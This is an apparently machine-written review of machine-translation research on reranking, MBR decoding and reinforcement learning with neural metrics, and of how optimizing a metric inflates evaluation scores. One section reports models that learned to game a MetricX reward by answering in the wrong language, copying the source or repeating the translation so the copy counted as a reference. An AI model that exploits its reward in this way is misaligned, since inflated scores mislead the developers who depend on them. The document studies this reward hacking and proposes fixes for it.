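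N-best reranking did much better in more recent human ratings. Tan and colleagues had four bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations of 50 passages. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for the smallest model, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. The human reference got 73.5. COMETKIWI is a newer metric than COMET-QE, which may explain some of the improvement. The comparison was also easier, because the baseline was a single random sample, which is often worse than the output of beam search.

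The same method failed on English–Icelandic, which the models handled poorly. All but the largest often mixed other languages, such as Chinese, into their output. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ dropped for these models while every neural metric kept rising.

### Repeated phrases

In an appendix, Ramos and colleagues show cases in which MBR with COMET chose a translation that repeats itself, even though selecting for agreement among candidates should make bizarre outputs unlikely to be chosen. For the English headline "Seehofer: 'Borders will not be cordoned off'", it selected an output that contained a reasonable German translation seven times and then broke off.

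This may be because COMET averages its token vectors over the whole text, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. If a sentence appears seven times, the average may stay close to the average for a single copy, so the repetition may barely change the score. BLEU would penalize the same output heavily.

Applying MBR to the RL-trained model produced a normal translation in all three cases shown. The researchers had picked these as the worst examples from a test set of about 3,000 sentences, so three successes don't establish that RL fixes the problem. The repetitions do seem to be linked to a broader weakness on exceptionally long sentences, where the quality of MBR's output dropped noticeably. It dropped less when RL was followed by MBR.

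### What each method costs to run

RL adds time only during training, while reranking adds time for every sentence the system translates. Ramos and colleagues measured both times in minutes on a single graphics card, with COMET as the metric.

| Dataset | Sentences in test set | RL training | Decoding after RL | N-best | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, WMT | 2,999 | 288 | 5 | 183 | 212 |
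| French, WMT | 1,500 | 242 | 3 | 50 | 55 |
| German, talks | 8,079 | 354 | 13 | 455 | 500 |
| French, talks | 8,597 | 403 | 16 | 625 | 660 |

On the German WMT data, normal decoding takes 5 minutes with or without RL. The point at which RL has paid for itself is therefore easy to calculate:

extra time for MBR = (212 − 5) / 2,999 ≈ 0.069 minutes per sentence, or about 4 seconds

break-even point = 288 / 0.069 ≈ 4,170 sentences

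The same calculation gives about 7,000 sentences for the French WMT data, 5,900 for the German talks and 5,400 for the French talks. A busy translation service would quickly exceed any of these figures. For a few important documents, MBR takes less time overall, and its user can switch to a better metric without retraining. But the two methods produce different translations, and the break-even point compares only their speed.

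MBR needs 100 times as many metric scores as N-best reranking, but it took at most 16% longer in these tests. Both methods must first generate 100 candidates, which probably takes most of the time. COMET also needs to convert each candidate into vectors only once, and then runs just its small final network for each of the 10,000 pairs.

*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that generating candidates is the bottleneck. It tested two methods that speed up MBR's comparisons but still generate every candidate. With up to 512 candidates from large language models, neither method made the whole process more than 5% faster.

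### How many candidates are enough?

In *Tower* (2024), MBR with COMET-22 and only 20 candidates improved the translations of a 13-billion-parameter model. For translation out of English on the 2023 WMT data, it raised BLEURT from 71.31 with beam search to 72.29.

Chen and colleagues let the number of candidates vary. Their system generates eight candidates at a time and stops once the best score has changed by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches. When that number was eight, N-best reranking ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as with all 512 candidates, and MBR ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast. Scores on other metrics were mostly equivalent.

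Stopping N-best reranking early sometimes even helped. With Hy-MT2, a specialized translation model, a window of four batches let the system stop after as few as 32 candidates, making the process about nine times as fast. The score on COMETKIWI, the metric used for selection, fell slightly, but chrF++ rose from 47.67 to 48.77, and scores from a large language model judge also improved. Considering more candidates had apparently made the system more likely to select a translation that COMETKIWI scored too highly. With Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, the same early stop lowered the neural scores.

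Speed matters because reranking is now standard among the best systems. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top entries in recent WMT competitions have used it, either to produce their translations or to build training data. In the second case, the extra computation is needed only once, much as with RL. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that rerank, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

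Martins's most recent work on the subject examines which sentences benefit from more candidates. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and measured how quality grew with the number available. For a small translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many others kept improving. For MBR, the best predictor of whether a sentence would benefit from more candidates was how much the existing ones differed in meaning. Checking this takes no extra computation because MBR already compares all the candidates. When they started with eight candidates per sentence and expanded only some of the sets to 256, choosing the most varied sets gave larger gains than choosing at random. They measured these MBR gains with COMET-22, the same metric used to select the translations,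 so the gains may be smaller for a human reader.

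## What goes wrong when an imperfect metric is optimized

When researchers optimize a translation system for a metric, the system may start to produce translations that the metric scores too highly, a problem known as over-optimization. If they then evaluate the system with the same metric or a similar one, they may miss the problem because the evaluating metric makes the same errors.

Suppose two candidate translations both deserve a score of 80, but a metric gives one 83 and the other 77. Reranking with that metric picks the one with 83, so the system appears to gain three points over its average candidate, although readers would see no improvement. A second metric would give the chosen translation about 80 on average if its errors were unrelated to the first metric's, but it would show the same false gain if it had the same errors.

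The 2024 paper had no human ratings and used BLEURT as its second metric. BLEURT's scores are a useful check only if it doesn't share COMET's errors.

### Metric interference

Martins later studied this problem with José Pombal, Nuno Guerreiro and Ricardo Rei. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, they define metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In an ordinary evaluation,

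score = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source sentence, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a related metric:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference is direct when M′ is used to select the translation from a set of candidates, as in N-best reranking and MBR. It is indirect when M′ influences the model's parameters through filtered training data or rewards. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and they tested one case of each.

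To test filtering, they trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on COMETKIWI, xCOMET or MetricX, a neural metric from Google. The three metric-based selections barely overlapped. On English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric, but the scores mostly indicated that filtering had helped. Training on COMETKIWI's selection beat training on random pairs on all nine evaluation metrics for all four language pairs.

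The main exception was the data xCOMET selected for English–German. Compared with random data, it lowered BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, but raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00. Evaluating with xCOMET alone would therefore have shown an improvement.

For the MBR test, they generated 20 candidates per sentence with the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel and Instituto Superior Técnico. These are the English–Chinese results:

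| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. A COMET difference of that size ordinarily means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but the researchers warn that this figure is probably too high here because of interference, which arises when the same metric is used both to choose translations and to evaluate them.

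The disagreement came from a minority of sentences. MBR raised COMET while chrF fell for about a third of the sentences, and the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63%. When the improvement came from using a larger model instead of MBR, they moved in the same direction for more than 70%. COMET also overstated the MBR system's advantage over its rivals when compared with human ratings from WMT24.

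### Is BLEURT independent of COMET?

COMET and BLEURT scores for individual English–Chinese translations correlate at 0.75, the highest correlation between COMET and any other metric in the study. Pombal and colleagues take this as a reason not to use either metric to check the other.

The correlation alone is weak evidence, though. COMET correlates more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with COMETKIWI (0.56), yet MBR with COMET sharply lowered chrF and raised COMETKIWI. Two accurate metrics will correlate because both track quality, so it is more important to know whether they overrate the same bad translations.

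MBR with COMET also raised BLEURT on the other three language pairs. That could equally reflect shared errors or better translations. The 2022 study of quality-aware decoding gives clearer evidence of shared errors, since BLEURT favored the COMET-QE reranking that annotators rated below beam search. BLEURT also has its own errors. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* cites earlier work in which models optimized for BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

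BLEURT is therefore a weak check on the 2024 results. When a system optimizes COMET, errors that the two metrics share would usually raise BLEURT too, so the gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points from MBR may be too large. Shared errors can't easily explain why RL failed to raise BLEURT. If anything, interference makes that result look worse for RL, because BLEURT showed no improvement despite being biased towards one.

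### The WMT24 ranking gap

At WMT24, the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 used MBR with COMET and ranked first on all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not on all of them according to human raters.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the language. Pombal and colleagues measured it with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently a metric and human raters prefer one system over another:

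accuracy = average over system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Each p is a p-value from a test of whether one system is better than the other. An accuracy of 1 means that the metric's scores and the raters' scores favor the same systems with the same confidence. The next table compares Tower-v2 with MBR only to its strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. MINTADJUST is the correction the researchers propose.

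| Language pair | COMET | chrF | MINTADJUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.996 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 | 0.985 |
| English–Chinese | 0.790 | 0.288 | 0.790 |
| English–German | 0.754 | 0.344 | 0.758 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 | 0.316 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.218 | 0.788 | 0.266 |

The COMET and chrF accuracies add up to roughly 1 on each of these pairs, as they would if the two metrics gave opposite results with near certainty. Human raters agreed with COMET on Czech and Russian, and mostly with chrF on Japanese and on Japanese–Chinese. So when COMET rises and chrF falls, the scores alone don't show whether a system has improved or has exploited COMET.

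### Correcting the score

MINTADJUST estimates what COMET would have scored if nobody had optimized it. It needs no human ratings and works as follows.

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output. The main experiment used Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, COMETKIWI, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
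4. For every translation by every competing system, compute the four other scores and let the forest predict COMET.
5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems by the result.

If MBR picks a translation that only COMET overrates, the other four scores will be ordinary, so the predicted score will be too. The correction will be too small if the other metrics also overrate the translation.

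The improvement over plain COMET was modest. Average accuracy rose from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among the strongest systems, but was practically unchanged over all comparisons involving the MBR system (0.8277 to 0.8278). The second average includes a gain on English–Japanese, from 0.548 to 0.602, and a larger loss on English–Ukrainian, from 0.814 to 0.715.

A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. This is more promising, but that version was the best of many that the researchers compared on the same human ratings, so it needs to be tested on another year's data.

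Switching to another neural metric would not have helped. Among the strong systems, xCOMET reached 0.6476 and MetricX 0.6522, both below COMET, even though COMET was the metric the system had optimized. The combined ranking method that the WMT24 organizers used also reached 0.6476.

### Exploited rewards in reinforcement learning

Errors in the metric can do more damage in RL than in MBR, because MBR only chooses among translations the model already produced, while RL can change the model until it produces outputs it would almost never have produced before.

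He and colleagues reported over-optimization of QE rewards in 2024 and added simple rules to penalize it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how extreme it can become. They trained language models on text in one language alone, with MetricX in its reference-free form as the reward, and found several ways in which a bad output could earn a high score:

- Output in the wrong language. MetricX gave −2.36, on a scale from −25 to 0, to a Korean translation of an English sentence meant for Chinese readers.
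- No translation at all. The model paraphrased the source or copied it, and an exact copy could earn a perfect score.
- Added or missing content.
- The same translation twice. MetricX can also work with a reference, which it receives as extra text in the same input, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. One very small model learned to do this every time.

Their remedy is a reward with three parts. A language identification program first checks the output. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25. Otherwise,

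reward = QE score + 20 · F

where F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. An embedding model finds pairs of words with similar meanings in context. Precision, P, is the number of matched pairs divided by the length of the translation, and recall, R, is the same number divided by the length of the source. F combines them as 2PR / (P + R).

If a 12-word translation of a 10-word source has 9 matched pairs, P is 0.75, R is 0.9 and F is about 0.82, which adds 16.4 points to the reward. If the model then adds 12 unnecessary words, P falls to 0.375 and F to about 0.53, and the reward drops by almost 6 points unless a higher QE score offsets the loss.

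The table shows what each part contributed when the researchers trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and the xCOMET scores include a penalty for output in the wrong language. Both sets of scores are for translation from seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
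| Original model, no RL | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| QE | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The human references averaged 62.0 tokens. With the language check but no word matching, the model's translations were still far too long and scored 3.35 spBLEU points below the original model's, yet this version had the highest xCOMET score. Here the reward was MetricX, so evaluating with a different neural metric again failed to reveal the problem.

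The full reward clearly improved the model. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 across 1,414 language directions. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the new Azerbaijani–Portuguese translations in 42% of cases and the old ones in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

Before RL, LLaMAX3 trailed Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB by about 7 points on spBLEU and 6 on xCOMET. RL closed the whole gap on xCOMET but less than a third of it on spBLEU, so some of the xCOMET gain may be inflated, although the two averages cover somewhat different languages.

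### What mixed rewards fix and what they leave

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before translating. When they used only COMET or COMETKIWI as the quality reward, that score rose during training while BLEU fell quickly, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. Using the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward raised both, which matches Tan and colleagues' mixed-reward result on English–Chinese.

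Mixing lexical and neural metrics helps because they have different weaknesses. *REBEAL* (2026) shows this by corrupting the references and checking whether the metrics still rank nine translation systems in the same order. When the references contained the wrong names, chrF reversed 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed 2 or 3. When the references were in the wrong language, chrF's ranking barely changed, but the neural metrics' rankings shifted. This evidence is indirect, because RL exploits errors in how metrics score translations, whereas *REBEAL* corrupted the references. But it suggests that when one kind of metric overrates an output, the other kind often will not.

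A mixed reward still can't penalize an error that none of its parts detects, and each new part can introduce new errors. The word-matching score in *Mending the Holes* rewarded words copied from the source, so Liu and colleagues had to add a second program that detects mixed-language output. The weights also need tuning. Raising the weight on word matching from 20 to 25 cut spBLEU on development data from 19.71 to 16.66.

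Mixing metrics in the reward also leaves fewer independent checks, because once BLEU is part of the reward, a higher BLEU score is no longer independent evidence of improvement. Ye and colleagues report a quality score that averages BLEU and COMET, which make up their reward, and COMETKIWI, which is closely related to COMET. On this score, their 14-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 by 66.62 to 66.05 in the subject areas it was trained on. GPT-5 was not trained on their reward, so the 0.57-point lead is weak evidence that readers would prefer the smaller model.

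### The case for metric rewards

Metric rewards can still improve translation despite over-optimization. Human raters preferred the output of RL in *Mending the Holes* and in the later work on word-level rewards by Ramos and colleagues. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) uses a QE model in place of human preferences in a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Human evaluation confirmed that the method worked. Translation improved in all the languages of a multilingual model, even when only some of them received this training. If the model had only learned to exploit the metric's errors in particular languages, the others would probably not have improved.

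Filtering is the safest of the three uses. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, it usually improved both lexical and neural metrics, whereas MBR with a neural metric lowered BLEU on every language pair. This is probably because filtering only determines which human translations the model imitates, so it can't reward a strange output that no human translator would write. The xCOMET failure on English–German shows that a poor selection can still do harm.

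All these successes also needed people, or at least several unrelated metrics, to tell a real gain from a false one.

### Having people evaluate every system

WMT25 relied on human evaluation to correct any bias towards reranked systems in its automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, but people evaluated only half of the pairs, so any such bias in the other half went uncorrected.

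WMT (2026) planned to go further. It would have no preliminary automatic ranking, and people would evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones and, if there were too many entries, the worst systems in the unrestricted track. It would also stop using automatic metrics to decide which systems to drop before human evaluation. Using them this way had favored systems that optimized the metrics, since a system with inflated scores could take a place from a better one.

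To keep the cost manageable, WMT planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on. It also planned to have evaluators compare translations with one another. The subtitle of the findings paper, "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale" (cited in *Hy-MT3*, 2026), suggests that the organizers carried out the plan.

Human evaluation is becoming more important because the metrics used to choose translations are changing too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models compare candidates two at a time and vote for the best. This avoids COMET but not metric interference. When Pombal and colleagues used the language model Prometheus 2 as the metric for MBR on Chinese–English, its rating of the output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and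 chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Results can be hard to interpret even when the metric played no part in building the systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that ranked machine translations corrected by people at 1.3 on average, ahead of every system. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, well behind several systems. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the evaluator may favor text that resembles machine translation. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

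WMT26 planned to provide no human references for many of its language pairs. BLEU, chrF and the standard version of COMET can't score those pairs, which leaves QE metrics as the main automatic option. Developers use these same metrics for N-best reranking.
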